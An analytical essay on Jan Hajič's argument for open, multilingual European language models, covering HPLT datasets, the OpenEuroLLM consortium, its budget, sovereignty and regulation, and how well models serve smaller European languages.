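# Jan Hajič's case for open multilingual models and European digital sovereignty

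## Who Jan Hajič is and what he built before 2025

Jan Hajič, a computational linguist at Charles University in Prague, argues that Europe should build its own large language models, the kind of program that runs inside ChatGPT and similar assistants. He says these models should work in every official EU language and in others, and that their makers should publish the training data and code as well as the finished model. He coordinates OpenEuroLLM, a project to build such models, which Charles University describes as a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and supercomputing centres. In 2025 he told the university's magazine, UK Forum, that the project's model should compete with existing ones and "work very well for all European languages".

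Hajič came to the subject through machine translation. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), he worked on translation between Czech and Russian at a Prague research institute from 1984, and was a visiting researcher at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in New York State from 1991 to 1993. There he joined Candide, a statistical translation project co-funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Earlier systems followed rules written by linguists. A statistical system learns which words and phrases correspond by counting how often they occur together in a large collection of existing translations, so its quality depends on the text available to its builders. Hajič has been at Charles University since 1991, apart from sabbaticals. He became a full professor there in 2008 and ran its Institute of Formal and Applied Linguistics from 2003 to 2012 before becoming its vice-director.

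Much of his own research went into treebanks, collections of text in which linguists have marked the grammatical structure of each sentence. A program can learn grammar from these markings, and researchers can use them to test it. Hajič and his colleagues published the Prague Dependency Treebank 2.0 in 2006, and he later helped to start Universal Dependencies, which applies one annotation scheme to many languages. Mikulová, Hajičová, Mírovský and colleagues (2026), including Hajič, describe a later version of the Prague treebank with more than 3 million words and punctuation marks, and further layers that mark, for example, which expressions refer to the same thing.

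He also directs LINDAT/CLARIAH-CZ, the Czech research infrastructure for open language resources, which joins 13 national institutes. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Jan Hajič* page, it grew out of LINDAT/CLARIN, the Czech part of a European network of language archives. The international team behind Universal Dependencies has released its data through the LINDAT digital library. Hajič had run a public archive for more than a decade before he turned to large models.

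### How a language model is made, and who gets to use it

Building a treebank takes years of expert labour, whereas a language model learns from unannotated text and needs far more of it than any group could annotate.

Developers first collect text, mostly from the web, and clean it. A tokenizer then splits it into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, each often a piece of a word. During training, the model takes a stretch of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually followed, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens, which is why training needs a supercomputer.

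The first stage of training produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. OpenEuroLLM's first model, from December 2026, is a base model, and the consortium warns in *Prelude 9B* that it has "no refusal behaviour or conversational ability" and that nobody should deploy it as a chatbot as it is. Later tuning, on examples and feedback, teaches a model to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Tuning costs much less than the first stage, so a company or ministry that could never train a large model may well be able to adapt one. A large model that others adapt in this way is called a foundation model.

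What users can do with a model depends on how much of it the developer releases. Many companies sell their models only as a paid service. Customers send text to the company's computers and receive text back, and the company can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. A developer can instead publish the weights, which lets anyone with sufficient hardware run the model, tune it, and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that the French company Mistral put the weights of its new model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, in October 2026.

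However, users cannot tell from the weights alone what text a model was trained on. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and documentation. With Prelude, OpenEuroLLM published the training data, code and settings, the logs, and intermediate versions of the model, although at release it was still preparing the data for the last phase of training. With this material, an outsider can measure how much Czech the training data contains, search it for someone's home address, or repeat the training with a different mixture of data.

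### A programme for language data, 2021–2022

Hajič was arguing for public data in many languages before ChatGPT existed. European Language Equality, an EU project with 52 partners, ran from January 2021 to June 2022. Its members drew up an agenda and a roadmap for achieving "digital language equality" by 2030, meaning that technology should serve all languages used in the EU, official or not. *The European Language Equality Project* (Way and Hajič, 2021) traces this work to a European Parliament resolution of September 2018, which passed by 592 votes to 45 and recommended, among other things, a large, long-term funding programme for language technology.

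Andy Way of Dublin City University coordinated the project, but Hajič had a substantial part in it. Charles University led the work on the situation in 2030, and Hajič presented the resulting vision at a conference in June 2022. The slides, *Language Technology Vision for 2030* (Hajič and Rehm, 2022), described multilingual and very large language models as both a challenge and an opportunity for languages with few digital resources. Hajič and Rehm wanted abundant data in all official, regional and other EU languages, held in repositories and open to commercial use. They also called for public money and a "fight on the legal front" over access to data. The agenda that Rehm and Way later revised for publication set two goals for 2030, language equality and the scientific goal of deep natural language understanding by machines.

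A very broad consortium agreed on these aims, and the vision Hajič presented had no budget. The aims are good evidence of what he was prepared to promote in 2022, but weaker evidence that anyone could achieve them.

### HPLT: from web archive to public dataset

A practical test began three months later with High Performance Language Technologies (HPLT), an EU project that Hajič coordinated. It was a three-year project that started in September 2022 (*HPLT's Second Data Release*, 2025). His partners were the universities of Edinburgh, Helsinki, Turku and Oslo, the Spanish company Prompsit, and computing centres in Czechia and Norway. He described the work in *High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2024), a set of slides for a conference on 29 April 2024.

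HPLT got its raw data from the Internet Archive, the San Francisco organisation that stores old copies of websites. The project aimed to download about 12 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and had downloaded almost 5 under a contract. Hajič planned to add data from Common Crawl, another web archive, but saw an advantage in the Internet Archive's deeper crawls and in its keeping whole documents, whereas Common Crawl limits their size.

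An archived web page is full of code, and the processing ran roughly as follows.

1. One program extracted the text from the archive files, and another repaired broken characters and removed leftover HTML.
2. Two language identifiers, FastText and CLD2, worked out which language the text was in.
3. A small statistical model scored the text for fluency, judging by its sequences of characters.
4. For version 1.2 the team removed duplicates, pages from a blocklist of adult sites, segments of fewer than five words, and documents in which a fifth or less of the segments matched the language on the label.
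5. The team packed the remaining text into files of manageable size, with a description of each document, and put them online.

For translation there was a further branch. Software split the documents into sentences, translated them into English, and paired up those that matched.

Version 1.2, from December 2023, held 8.4 terabytes of text in 75 languages. The team had filtered it from 1.7 petabytes of archived data, keeping about one part in 200. Hajič estimated that cleaning alone took 20 million CPU hours. The team released the data "as is" and promised to remove material on legitimate request. Hajič told his audience that copyright was a much bigger problem than privacy.

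The later releases are far larger. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) presents version 2, with 8 trillion tokens in 193 languages and the code to reproduce it. In October 2025 HPLT announced version 3.0, with 29 billion documents in 198 combinations of language and script. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), which Hajič co-wrote, reports about 30 trillion tokens, close to half of them in languages other than English. They include 3.2 billion tokens of Basque and 126 billion of Czech, compared with 67 billion Czech tokens in FineWeb, a similar collection from the company Hugging Face. The project was preparing a fourth and final release, but its download site still listed only three in June 2026, and version 3.0 went into Prelude.

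The size of a collection is a poor measure of how clean its text is. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which introduces a separate Somali collection, reports that 17.3 percent of HPLT's "cleaned" Somali text in version 2 consisted of exact duplicates. For that version, the HPLT team had looked for duplicates only within each crawl or collection, so a page saved by several crawlers could appear several times. For version 3.0, they compared documents across all the crawls, except in English, Russian and Chinese, which would have required too much computation. The average share of unique segments rose from 52 to 73 percent.

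Other faults remained. Native or fluent speakers read samples in 23 languages, and from their marks Oepen and colleagues estimate that 66 to 75 percent of the documents labeled Bosnian are in another language, mostly Serbian. For Asturian the range is 19 to 31 percent, while in most of the other languages such errors are rare. Judgments of style were much less reliable, with one Czech reader marking 34 percent of the texts as unnatural and another marking 1 percent. In as many as 25 of the smaller collections, particularly African ones, more than half the documents come from biblical websites, from which a model can learn grammar but little about how people write to a doctor or a tax office.

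Oepen and colleagues also trained small models on 100 billion tokens from each of four collections and compared them on tests in seven languages. Google's older MADLAD-400 came first, HPLT 3.0 second, and FineWeb and HPLT 2.0 tied for third. This ranking is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that HPLT 3.0 allows better performance than comparable resources. But every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the comparison didn't measure any benefit from HPLT having five times as much non-English material as MADLAD-400. The result supports the modest claim that a public consortium had produced data of competitive quality, in much greater quantity, and had published a test in which its data came second.

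### The first models

By April 2024, Hajič reported, HPLT had also trained 75 small models for analysing text, one per language, and had finished several that could write. FinGPT, with up to 13 billion weights, handled Finnish, and NORA.LLM handled Norwegian. Poro 34B covered Finnish and English and was also trained on program code. The project was still building two more, Viking and Europa, with the Finnish company Silo AI and others. CORDIS's *High Performance Language Technologies*, the EU's public record of the project, lists the 2023 FinGPT paper among the project's publications. These models are outdated by the standards of late 2026. Mistral's model of October 2026 has a trillion weights, about thirty times as many as Poro.

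The later work on version 3.0 shows more clearly what the data could do. The team trained 57 more single-language models, each with only about 275 million weights, and tested them on pairs of sentences that differed by one grammatical error. On average, the models picked the correct sentence 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 91.4 percent for Google's mT5-xxl, a much larger multilingual model. The Norwegian model clearly failed, scoring 40.6 percent against mT5-xxl's 71.8, though on a different and messier test. The comparison measures only grammar, not whether a small model knows facts or can reason.

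Public computing made these experiments possible. According to Slator's *Brand-New Massive Multilingual Dataset for Machine Translation*, the first HPLT models were all trained on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that was then the fastest in Europe, while Hajič's team cleaned the data on Czech and Norwegian machines. He listed sharing work between European centres among the project's goals, along with open publication and models for the 24 official EU languages and at least 16 others. He later repeated all of these goals in his case for OpenEuroLLM. In April 2024, however, none of the finished generative models covered more than two human languages, and Hajič did not yet argue in his slides that Europe should free itself from foreign suppliers.

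## The 2025 case for independence and full openness

OpenEuroLLM began work on 1 February 2025, and its partners held their opening meeting in Prague five weeks later. Charles University listed the partners as eleven universities and research organisations, five companies, and four computing centres that belong to EuroHPC, the joint European programme for public supercomputers. The universities of Helsinki, Oslo and Turku and the company Prompsit had already worked with Hajič on HPLT. The newcomers included Aleph Alpha in Germany and LightOn in France.

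Hajič leads the project with Peter Sarlin of the Finnish company AMD Silo AI. AMD, a US chipmaker, had bought Silo AI the year before for $665 million, according to TNW's *European AI alliance unveils LLM alternative to Silicon Valley and DeepSeek* (2025). An American-owned company therefore helps run a project meant to make Europe more independent. If AMD closed or redirected its Finnish laboratory, the consortium would lose expertise but keep everything it had already published.

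Reports of the budget differ. Sarlin told TNW that the project had €52 million, plus a promise of computing time that might be worth more than that. Three days later, Expats.cz's *Charles University leads EU challenger to OpenAI and DeepSeek language models* (2025) gave €34 million. ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* gives €37.4 million. When the first model came out, the Czech journalist Jan Sedlák put the budget at about 860 million crowns, mostly from grants (*Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*), which is also about €34 million at the exchange rate Expats.cz used. None of these outlets explains Sarlin's higher figure.

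Expats.cz's *Czechia launches international project to build multilingual AI language model* (2025) mentions a larger sum, more than €80 million for follow-up initiatives. In a seminar talk that month, *OpenEuroLLM*, Hajič (2025) gave about €80 million as the total for a group of projects that includes OpenEuroLLM, a coordinating project, and LLMs4EU, which is to adapt models to particular uses. The European Commission pays only part of the cost. Hajič gave the co-funding rate as 25 or 50 percent. According to Výzkumné infrastruktury's *The Ministry of Education will co-fund the building of a large AI*, the Czech education ministry offered to pay the national share.

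### Companies, public services and sovereignty

At the Prague meeting, Hajič said that European companies "need open access to high quality AI technologies" to compete in the global market, as reported in Charles University's *Budování velkého jazykového modelu AI odstartovalo na Univerzitě Karlově* (2025). He said open models would also add to Europe's digital sovereignty, its ability to use, control and replace the technology it relies on, and help public institutions deliver services efficiently. Multilingual models, he added, would preserve linguistic and cultural diversity.

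He did not explain why companies need a new European model for this when they can already buy access to foreign ones or download their weights, but his colleagues gave more detail. Edouard Geoffrois, who directs ALT-EDIC, a European language technology alliance in the consortium, told Charles University that many small businesses cannot afford the big commercial models, or want to be sure that a model stays available and runs on their own machines. Sarlin gave the examples of a healthcare company building assistants for doctors and a bank offering personalised services, which would both need models they "control and own".

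These are good reasons to want open weights, but open weights don't give European companies a lead over anyone else. The consortium released Prelude under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets a company in Texas or Shenzhen use it on the same terms as one in Brno. An open model can still raise the general standard of European companies' work. The European Commission makes this argument in *Europe’s Open-Source AI Landscape*, where it reports that only 14 percent of EU companies used AI in 2024 and suggests that cheap, reusable tools could raise the share. To give European companies an advantage over foreign competitors, the model would have to be better at something Europeans particularly need, most obviously their own languages.

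The public-service argument is less developed. Hajič named no particular service at the launch, and his March slides mention only e-government and education. A stronger argument could be made that a ministry summarising medical records or answering letters about tax has good reason to keep the text on its own computers. However, it could do so with any capable open-weight model, wherever the developer was based.

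Hajič asserted, without elaborating, that open models contribute to sovereignty. In his launch statements and slides, he named no American or Chinese supplier and did not explain how dependence might hurt. Journalists named the rivals; TNW presented the project as an alternative to Silicon Valley and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June 2025, Hajič showed nearly the same slides at a meeting in Poznań, again with a single line on sovereignty.

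### When a supplier cuts off access

A year later, a US ban showed the risk of that dependence. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from using the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department used national security export controls, and the ban also applied to foreign nationals living in the United States. It covered two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By November the research group Epoch AI was testing a public successor, Fable 5.2, so the interruption was not permanent for everyone. But a European bank that had built its services on Fable 5 would have lost them as soon as Anthropic cut off access.

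In *Zákaz Mythosu je dalším „proplesknutím“ Evropy*, Sedlák concluded that Europe cannot rely on American technology. He also pointed to US threats to switch off the Starlink satellite network, to American laws that give the authorities access to Europeans' data in American clouds, and to an earlier attempt to limit some European allies' access to AI chips, which Czech pressure helped stop. But he objected to pursuing sovereignty through protectionism and more regulation.

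The same column gives a counterexample, the Czech start-up Aisle, which looks for security flaws in software, one of the tasks for which Mythos had become known. Its co-founder Stanislav Fořt said that Aisle often beats Mythos at finding previously unknown flaws, with widely used open models that customers can run in a closed environment in Europe. This supports Hajič on openness more than on the need for European models, since Aisle's protection comes from running the models itself.

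Chinese developers already publish strong models that anyone can run in this way. Sedlák writes that Western companies use them heavily, though not all admit it. Once a company in Prague has downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor the Chinese government can take them back. A Chinese open-weight model is therefore enough for a European company that worries only about losing access to the model it uses today.

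A fully open European model would also include the training data and code. A ministry that distrusted a model's answers about Taiwan, for example, could look for the documents behind them and, in principle, retrain the model without those documents. But retraining is expensive. Prelude's training took 1,024 Nvidia chips on a public supercomputer, so mainly institutions with access to such a machine could retrain a model, and they would still depend on American hardware.

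The supply of future versions is a separate problem. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, as well as access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A European company running a downloaded Chinese model could therefore keep using it. New open-source exports of the listed technologies would need a licence, though under a simplified procedure. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. The government said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, so the draft is weak evidence of a coming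 cut-off. But it shows that access to the next Chinese model could depend on a decision in Beijing, unlike continued use of the current one.

OpenEuroLLM cannot guarantee its own next model either. The three-year project ends in January 2028, and any successor will need new funding. But another group could continue the work from the published data and code. If a Chinese company stopped publishing, its users could keep tuning the last model but could not rebuild it. This is the best sovereignty argument for full openness, but Hajič did not make it in his 2025 statements.

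### Openness as proof of compliance

Hajič told Charles University that because the project would be open from the training data to the final model, "we will be able to prove that we meet all European regulations", which he said matters for using the models in practice. Expats.cz described these rules as European standards for data use and privacy. A company that adopts a fully open model can check the training data itself or hire a lawyer to do so, instead of trusting the developer's account as it would have to with a closed model.

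The main law on models is the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has placed duties on developers of new general-purpose models. Article 53 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a developer to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build the model into their own products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of data mining;
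- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation and information duties, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

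Prelude is far below that threshold. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per training token. Sedlák gives figures of 9 billion weights and about 10 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × (9 × 10⁹) × 10¹³, or about 5.4 × 10²³ operations, which is about 5 percent of the threshold. The rules may still change before the project ends. In June 2026 the EU gave final approval to relaxing parts of the Act and extended some deadlines, according to e15's *Brusel přitvrdil vůči umělé inteligenci. Definitivně zakázal populární svlékací aplikace*.

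The Act thus requires less of open developers, and most of the remaining obligations concern training data. Hajič's argument works for the required summary of that data, since publishing the data itself discloses far more. It works only partly for copyright, because openness lets others check whether a developer has complied but doesn't ensure compliance. For example, a novelist can search open data for her book, and if it was included without a legal basis, she has evidence.

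Publishing training data also creates a legal problem that secretive developers avoid, because they only copy other people's work onto their own machines, while an open consortium also distributes it to the public. The EU's 2019 copyright directive permits copying for text and data mining, though rightsholders can opt out unless the purpose is scientific research, and its mining exceptions do not include a right to republish the works. OpenEuroLLM applied the Apache 2.0 licence to Prelude's training data too, but a licence can only pass on rights that the licensor holds, so it cannot settle the rights of people whose web pages are in the data. Personal information is a similar problem, because publishing a dataset makes any address or phone number in it easier to find.

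Hajič had already called copyright a much bigger problem than privacy in his 2024 talk on HPLT. The HPLT team promised to remove material on request, but removal only helps with future downloads. It does not delete copies already downloaded or undo a text's influence on a finished model. In March 2025 he listed legal experts among the members of OpenEuroLLM's advisory board, but the promise to prove compliance with "all" European rules included no explanation of how the project would handle copyright.

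Developers could avoid much of the problem by training on text whose licence allows reuse. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a collection built on this principle, with about 211 billion tokens of web pages, curated sources and text written by other models. About 200 billion tokens are strictly permissive, and the rest come from sources its makers judged to carry little legal risk. Wikipedia is the largest single component. In their experiments, models trained on MixtureVitae did better than those trained on other permissively licensed collections. The largest, with 1.7 billion weights, came close to the results of training on DCLM, a web collection not restricted to permissive licences, which the OpenEuroLLM team later used for Prelude.

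Encouragingly, this suggests that careful licensing reduces quality less than one might expect. But MixtureVitae is only about 2 percent of the size of Prelude's training run, and the test models were small. MixtureVitae also includes worked instructions and reasoning examples, which may help on benchmarks in particular. A consortium that wants dozens of languages would struggle to find enough permissively licensed text in many of them, especially the smaller ones. The Czech part of HPLT 3.0 alone is more than half as large as all of MixtureVitae, but most of it is ordinary web text whose authors never granted a licence.

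### A public good?

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody is excluded from it, as with street lighting. A published model fits the definition well, since a thousand companies can download the same weights without using them up, and the licence allows anyone to use them. Private companies tend to produce too few public goods because they cannot charge for them, which gives governments a reason to pay.

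Hajič could have used this argument, but the term "public good" does not appear in his launch statements or his 2025 slides. He spoke of "open access" and of models that would "democratize access" to technology. The European Commission applies the term to Europe's AI computing centres, which offer small companies free processor time. The label does not fit those centres well in the economic sense, because when one company uses an hour of processor time, no other company can use it. The same is true of the computers that run a downloaded model.

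Companies in China, France and elsewhere already give away model weights, so the market failure is only partial, but they publish training data much less often. The case for public money is therefore stronger for open data and for languages with few paying customers than for another general-purpose model. That case is also in tension with Hajič's argument about competitiveness, since a public good helps Europe's competitors too.

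### Money, partners and being late

The most obvious objection is the budget. Euronews (2026) puts annual venture investment in AI at $60–70 billion in the United States and $7–8 billion in the EU. Even the higher estimate of OpenEuroLLM's three-year budget is less than 1 percent of the EU figure for a single year. In *Evropa a špičková AI*, Nič (2026) reports an estimate from a 14-member council that includes the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager. The council estimated that a serious attempt to catch up with the best models would cost about €800 billion in the first three years, at least 15,000 times OpenEuroLLM's budget, and it did not recommend building a European ChatGPT.

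At the Prague meeting, Hajič said he hoped for models that would be competitive with those available in three years' time. The project's budget is too small to compete with the best models from American companies, if he meant those. Competing with open models of similar size is a reasonable aim, and benchmarks can show whether the project achieves it.

The Czech developer Luka Budík, co-owner of the AI Institute project, had recommended the more modest aim in February 2025. Expats.cz quoted him as expecting "a more specialized European solution" instead of a direct competitor to the leading models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. He said that developing a language model no longer had to cost billions. That is true of useful models, but not of the leading ones. In November 2026, Novinky.cz's *Závod o nejvýkonnější AI přeje gigantům. Šanci dává menším firmám i čeština* described the most powerful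 models as increasingly expensive to develop, and cheaper models for particular tasks or local languages as an opportunity for smaller companies.

The consortium's plan is closer to Budík's advice than headlines about a challenger to OpenAI suggest. Sarlin told TNW that the aim was to create infrastructure on which companies could build, not a general-purpose chatbot. Hajič's slides similarly put general multilingual models first, then their adaptation to commerce, government and education. The base model is still a general one, however, and has to be good enough for others to want to specialise it.

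Twenty partners in many countries also have to agree on data, design and schedule, which a single company can settle much faster. Sarlin answered that Europe had suffered from "many small, fragmented projects" and that this one brought the leading organisations together. It did so only in part, since Hajič's June 2025 slides list a separate project with almost the same name, EuroLLM, from the University of Edinburgh and the company Unbabel, as an informal partner. In March 2025 Expats.cz reported a plan to deliver a first version in 18 months, but Prelude appeared 22 months after the project began. A four-month delay is modest for a project of this kind, although models become outdated quickly. Hajič seems to have expected something like this. In the headline of an earlier Lupa.cz interview, which Sedlák links to, Hajič concedes that it is late and that everything takes time in the EU, but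 promises that they will manage.

The economist Tomáš Sedláček, director of the Václav Havel Library in Prague, doubts that being late to AI matters much. In *V závodě o AI jsme pozadu za Amerikou i Čínou*, Sedláček (2026) asks whether anyone remembers which country invented electricity or the internet, or whether it made much money from them, now that everyone has both. His column appeared on 25 June 2026, less than two weeks after the United States cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. Electricity spread because engineers everywhere could learn how to generate it, and a country with its own power stations does not need the inventor's permission to use it. A model behind a foreign company's paywall is more like electricity from a single cable across the border. Sedláček may well be right about the long run, provided that enough people outside the leading companies have the knowledge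 and data to build these models.

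## Smaller European languages and the attempt to serve them, 2025 to early 2026

A European model has its best chance of competing with American and Chinese models in the languages that matter least to those models' developers. In March 2025, Hajič told Charles University that OpenEuroLLM would cover at least 32 languages: the 24 official EU languages and eight from countries negotiating to join. The project would also try to include "the big languages that are important for trade" with the rest of the world. By June, he was planning for data in at least 37 languages.

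Hajič's claim that multilingual models preserve linguistic and cultural diversity also appears in *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, on the OpenEuroLLM consortium's website. A model can help preserve a language without doing much for the culture. One that writes good Maltese makes it easier to keep using Maltese at work, but it does little for Maltese culture if all its information comes from American web pages.

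### Why some languages fare badly

The most obvious cause is a shortage of text. *EuroLLM-9B* (2025), from a separate European project, says that existing open models focus on English and a few other languages with plenty of data. Oepen and colleagues report that even HPLT 3.0 has 16 trillion tokens of English but only 3.1 billion of Galician. Figures in *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026), which Hajič co-wrote, imply that HPLT 3.0 has only about a billion tokens each of Maltese and Irish, or one for every 16,000 in English.

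The Czech developer Luka Budík estimated that European text makes up only 3 percent of training data. Outsiders cannot check this figure for closed models. In HPLT 3.0, French and Spanish alone account for about 4 percent of all tokens.

The tokenizer can also put a language at a disadvantage before training begins. A common method of building one starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a set size. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while a Czech noun, whose ending changes with case and number, stays in several pieces.

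The extra pieces cost money. Idahl and colleagues translated about 100 billion tokens of English into 36 languages and got about 4.8 trillion tokens, an average of 133 billion per language, so the same content took about a third more tokens. Suppose a ministry has a million letters to summarise, each 900 tokens long in English and 1,200 in its own language, and a company charges €2 per million input tokens. Reading the letters would cost €1,800 in English and €2,400 in the ministry's language. A model's context, the number of tokens it can take into account at once, is also limited. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, a model could compare 36 of the English letters but only 27 of the others. Replies would take longer too, because models write one token at a time.

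This is a rough average from a tokenizer with good coverage of European languages, so the penalty can be much larger with a worse one. Developers can reduce it by choosing a more balanced sample. The developers of *MiniLingua* (2025), a small open model for European languages, tried four samples, including one with only 20 percent English and at least 3 percent of every other language. Their tokenizer needed noticeably fewer tokens for Greek, Bulgarian, Finnish and Czech than those of GPT-4o and EuroLLM, and they found that the sample could matter more than the size of the vocabulary. Developers have to choose the sample before training the model, because the model learns its weights for one particular set of tokens.

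Developers who rely on translated tests may never notice the remaining problem, which is that a model can lack knowledge of a country and its culture. Many popular multilingual tests are translations of English material. One of them, Belebele, asks multiple-choice questions about short passages in 122 language variants, according to TildeAI's *TildeOpen 30b*. A Finnish translation of an English test shows whether a model can follow Finnish, but not whether it knows a Finnish proverb or how Finns apply for housing benefit.

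### How large the gap is now

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares the EuroLLM team's newest model with twelve others. The table gives some of the scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, and on MMLU-ProX, its multilingual adaptation. The two sets of questions may not match exactly, so differences of about a point mean little.

| Model | Developer's country | English | German | Czech | Loss from English to Czech |
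|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | China | 74.1 | 70.7 | 71.0 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | France | 67.4 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | United States | 66.6 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 5.5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | United States | 66.5 | 59.5 | 56.7 | 9.8 |
| EuroLLM-22B | several European countries | 50.8 | 46.1 | 46.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | United States | 45.8 | 36.2 | 33.4 | 12.4 |

The stronger models did only slightly worse in Czech, and Qwen, a Chinese model, did about as well in Czech as in German. It beat EuroLLM, which was built for Europeans, by 24 points in Czech, so it would have been the better choice for a company that wanted hard questions answered in that language.

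The gap seems to have narrowed. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in July 2024, scored 12.4 points lower in Czech than in English. For two models from spring 2025, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-14B, the differences were 5.8 and 4.3 points. Their somewhat larger size probably explains part of the improvement, since the difference was only 2.6 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 of December 2024. The gap does not narrow automatically, however, since OLMo-3-7B, a newer and fully open American model, scored 18.3 points lower in Czech.

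Results on other tests are less encouraging. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, Qwen-3-32B scored 87.4 in English, 83.1 in French, 76.2 in Slovak and 74.5 in Hungarian. Bad translations of the questions could explain some of the gap.

The EuroLLM team labels its averages as results for the 24 official EU languages, but the MMLU-ProX average covers seven of them, and the detailed HellaSwag results cover twelve. Neither set includes Maltese or Irish, so the small gap for Czech is no evidence of a small gap for those languages. Czech has over a hundred times as much text in HPLT 3.0 as either of them. The comparison also leaves out closed models such as GPT and Claude, and by December 2026 all the models in it are at least a generation old.

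### Reference models and language mixes

To study languages individually, HPLT and OpenEuroLLM trained the same small model 38 times, once per language. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025), each model has 2.15 billion weights, uses the same design and tokenizer, and was trained on 100 billion tokens, which took about 3,000 GPU hours on LUMI. If the Latvian model does worse than the Danish one, its size cannot be the reason, so researchers can look for the cause in the training text, the tokenizer or the test. They can also see when a model stopped improving, because the team published a copy of it for every 1,000 training steps.

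The same number of training tokens can contain different amounts of distinct text, though. When Oepen and colleagues trained models of the same size on HPLT 3.0, they repeated the data for languages with fewer than 100 billion tokens. The Basque collection is so small that training went through all of it about 31 times.

Researchers cannot learn from monolingual models how to combine languages in one model. With a fixed number of training tokens, adding Czech text leaves less room for other text, but a model can also transfer what it learns in one language to another. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) describes a range of 2-billion-parameter models that the consortium trained on 4 trillion tokens, forty times as many as the reference models, to find the best proportion of each language. The update explains how the results will inform larger models but doesn't report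 the results themselves.

In one series of runs, an outside study, *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), raised the English share of the training data from 20 to 60 percent while keeping the amount of other text almost constant. Bulgarian stayed at about 2.6 billion tokens, but its share fell from 2.3 to 1.2 percent because the English text grew from 22 to 134 billion tokens. If the Bulgarian scores held up in such runs, a developer could add English without harming Bulgarian, provided that the training budget also grew. A low percentage for a small language therefore does not prove neglect, because the absolute amount and quality of its text also matter.

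### Translating the web

Because no data mixture can supply text that doesn't exist, the consortium's most ambitious remedy, MultiSynt, creates new text by machine translation. Idahl and colleagues took about 155 million English web pages that an automatic filter had rated highly and translated them into 36 languages. Large translation models handled up to 16 of these languages, using about 3.1 million GPU hours, about 27 times as many as all 38 reference models together. Much smaller programs, which translate sentence by sentence, covered all 36.

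MultiSynt is much larger than HPLT 3.0 for the smallest languages, with 182 times as much Maltese and 153 times as much Irish. HPLT is still five to six times larger for German and Spanish.

To test the translations, the team trained models of the same size as the reference models. On average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on MultiSynt needed 28 billion tokens to match the scores that models trained on HPLT 2.0 reached after 100 billion. At 100 billion tokens, the MultiSynt models scored about 15 percent higher.

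Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that this result may overstate the benefit of translation. The English pages had passed a stricter quality filter than the HPLT text, which could explain the whole gain. Many of the tests were themselves translations from English, and their questions tended to resemble MultiSynt's documents more than HPLT's. The team also trained each model only once.

The tests also did not detect differences in translation quality. Native speakers of seven languages, one for each, had rated the best large translation model well above the small programs, yet Swedish models trained on the output of either did equally well on the standard tests. A difference appeared only when the team used another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, to score the fluency of free writing. On those scores, the models trained on translations were at least as fluent as one trained on native text. Human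 readers, by contrast, preferred the HPLT models more often in five of six languages, including Swedish and Finnish. With only 482 judgments in all, half of them for Swedish, neither result settles the matter, but a model's scores shouldn't outweigh human judgment on whether Swedish sounds natural.

Norwegian gives the clearest evidence of what translation leaves out. Throughout training, models trained on native text did better than those trained on translations at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster NRK. This was true of both written standards, Bokmål and the less common Nynorsk. On Norwegian versions of two American tests of common sense and elementary science, the models trained on translations eventually did better. Models can evidently learn general knowledge in a new language from translated pages, but not expressions that no English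 writer used or local facts missing from the English pages.

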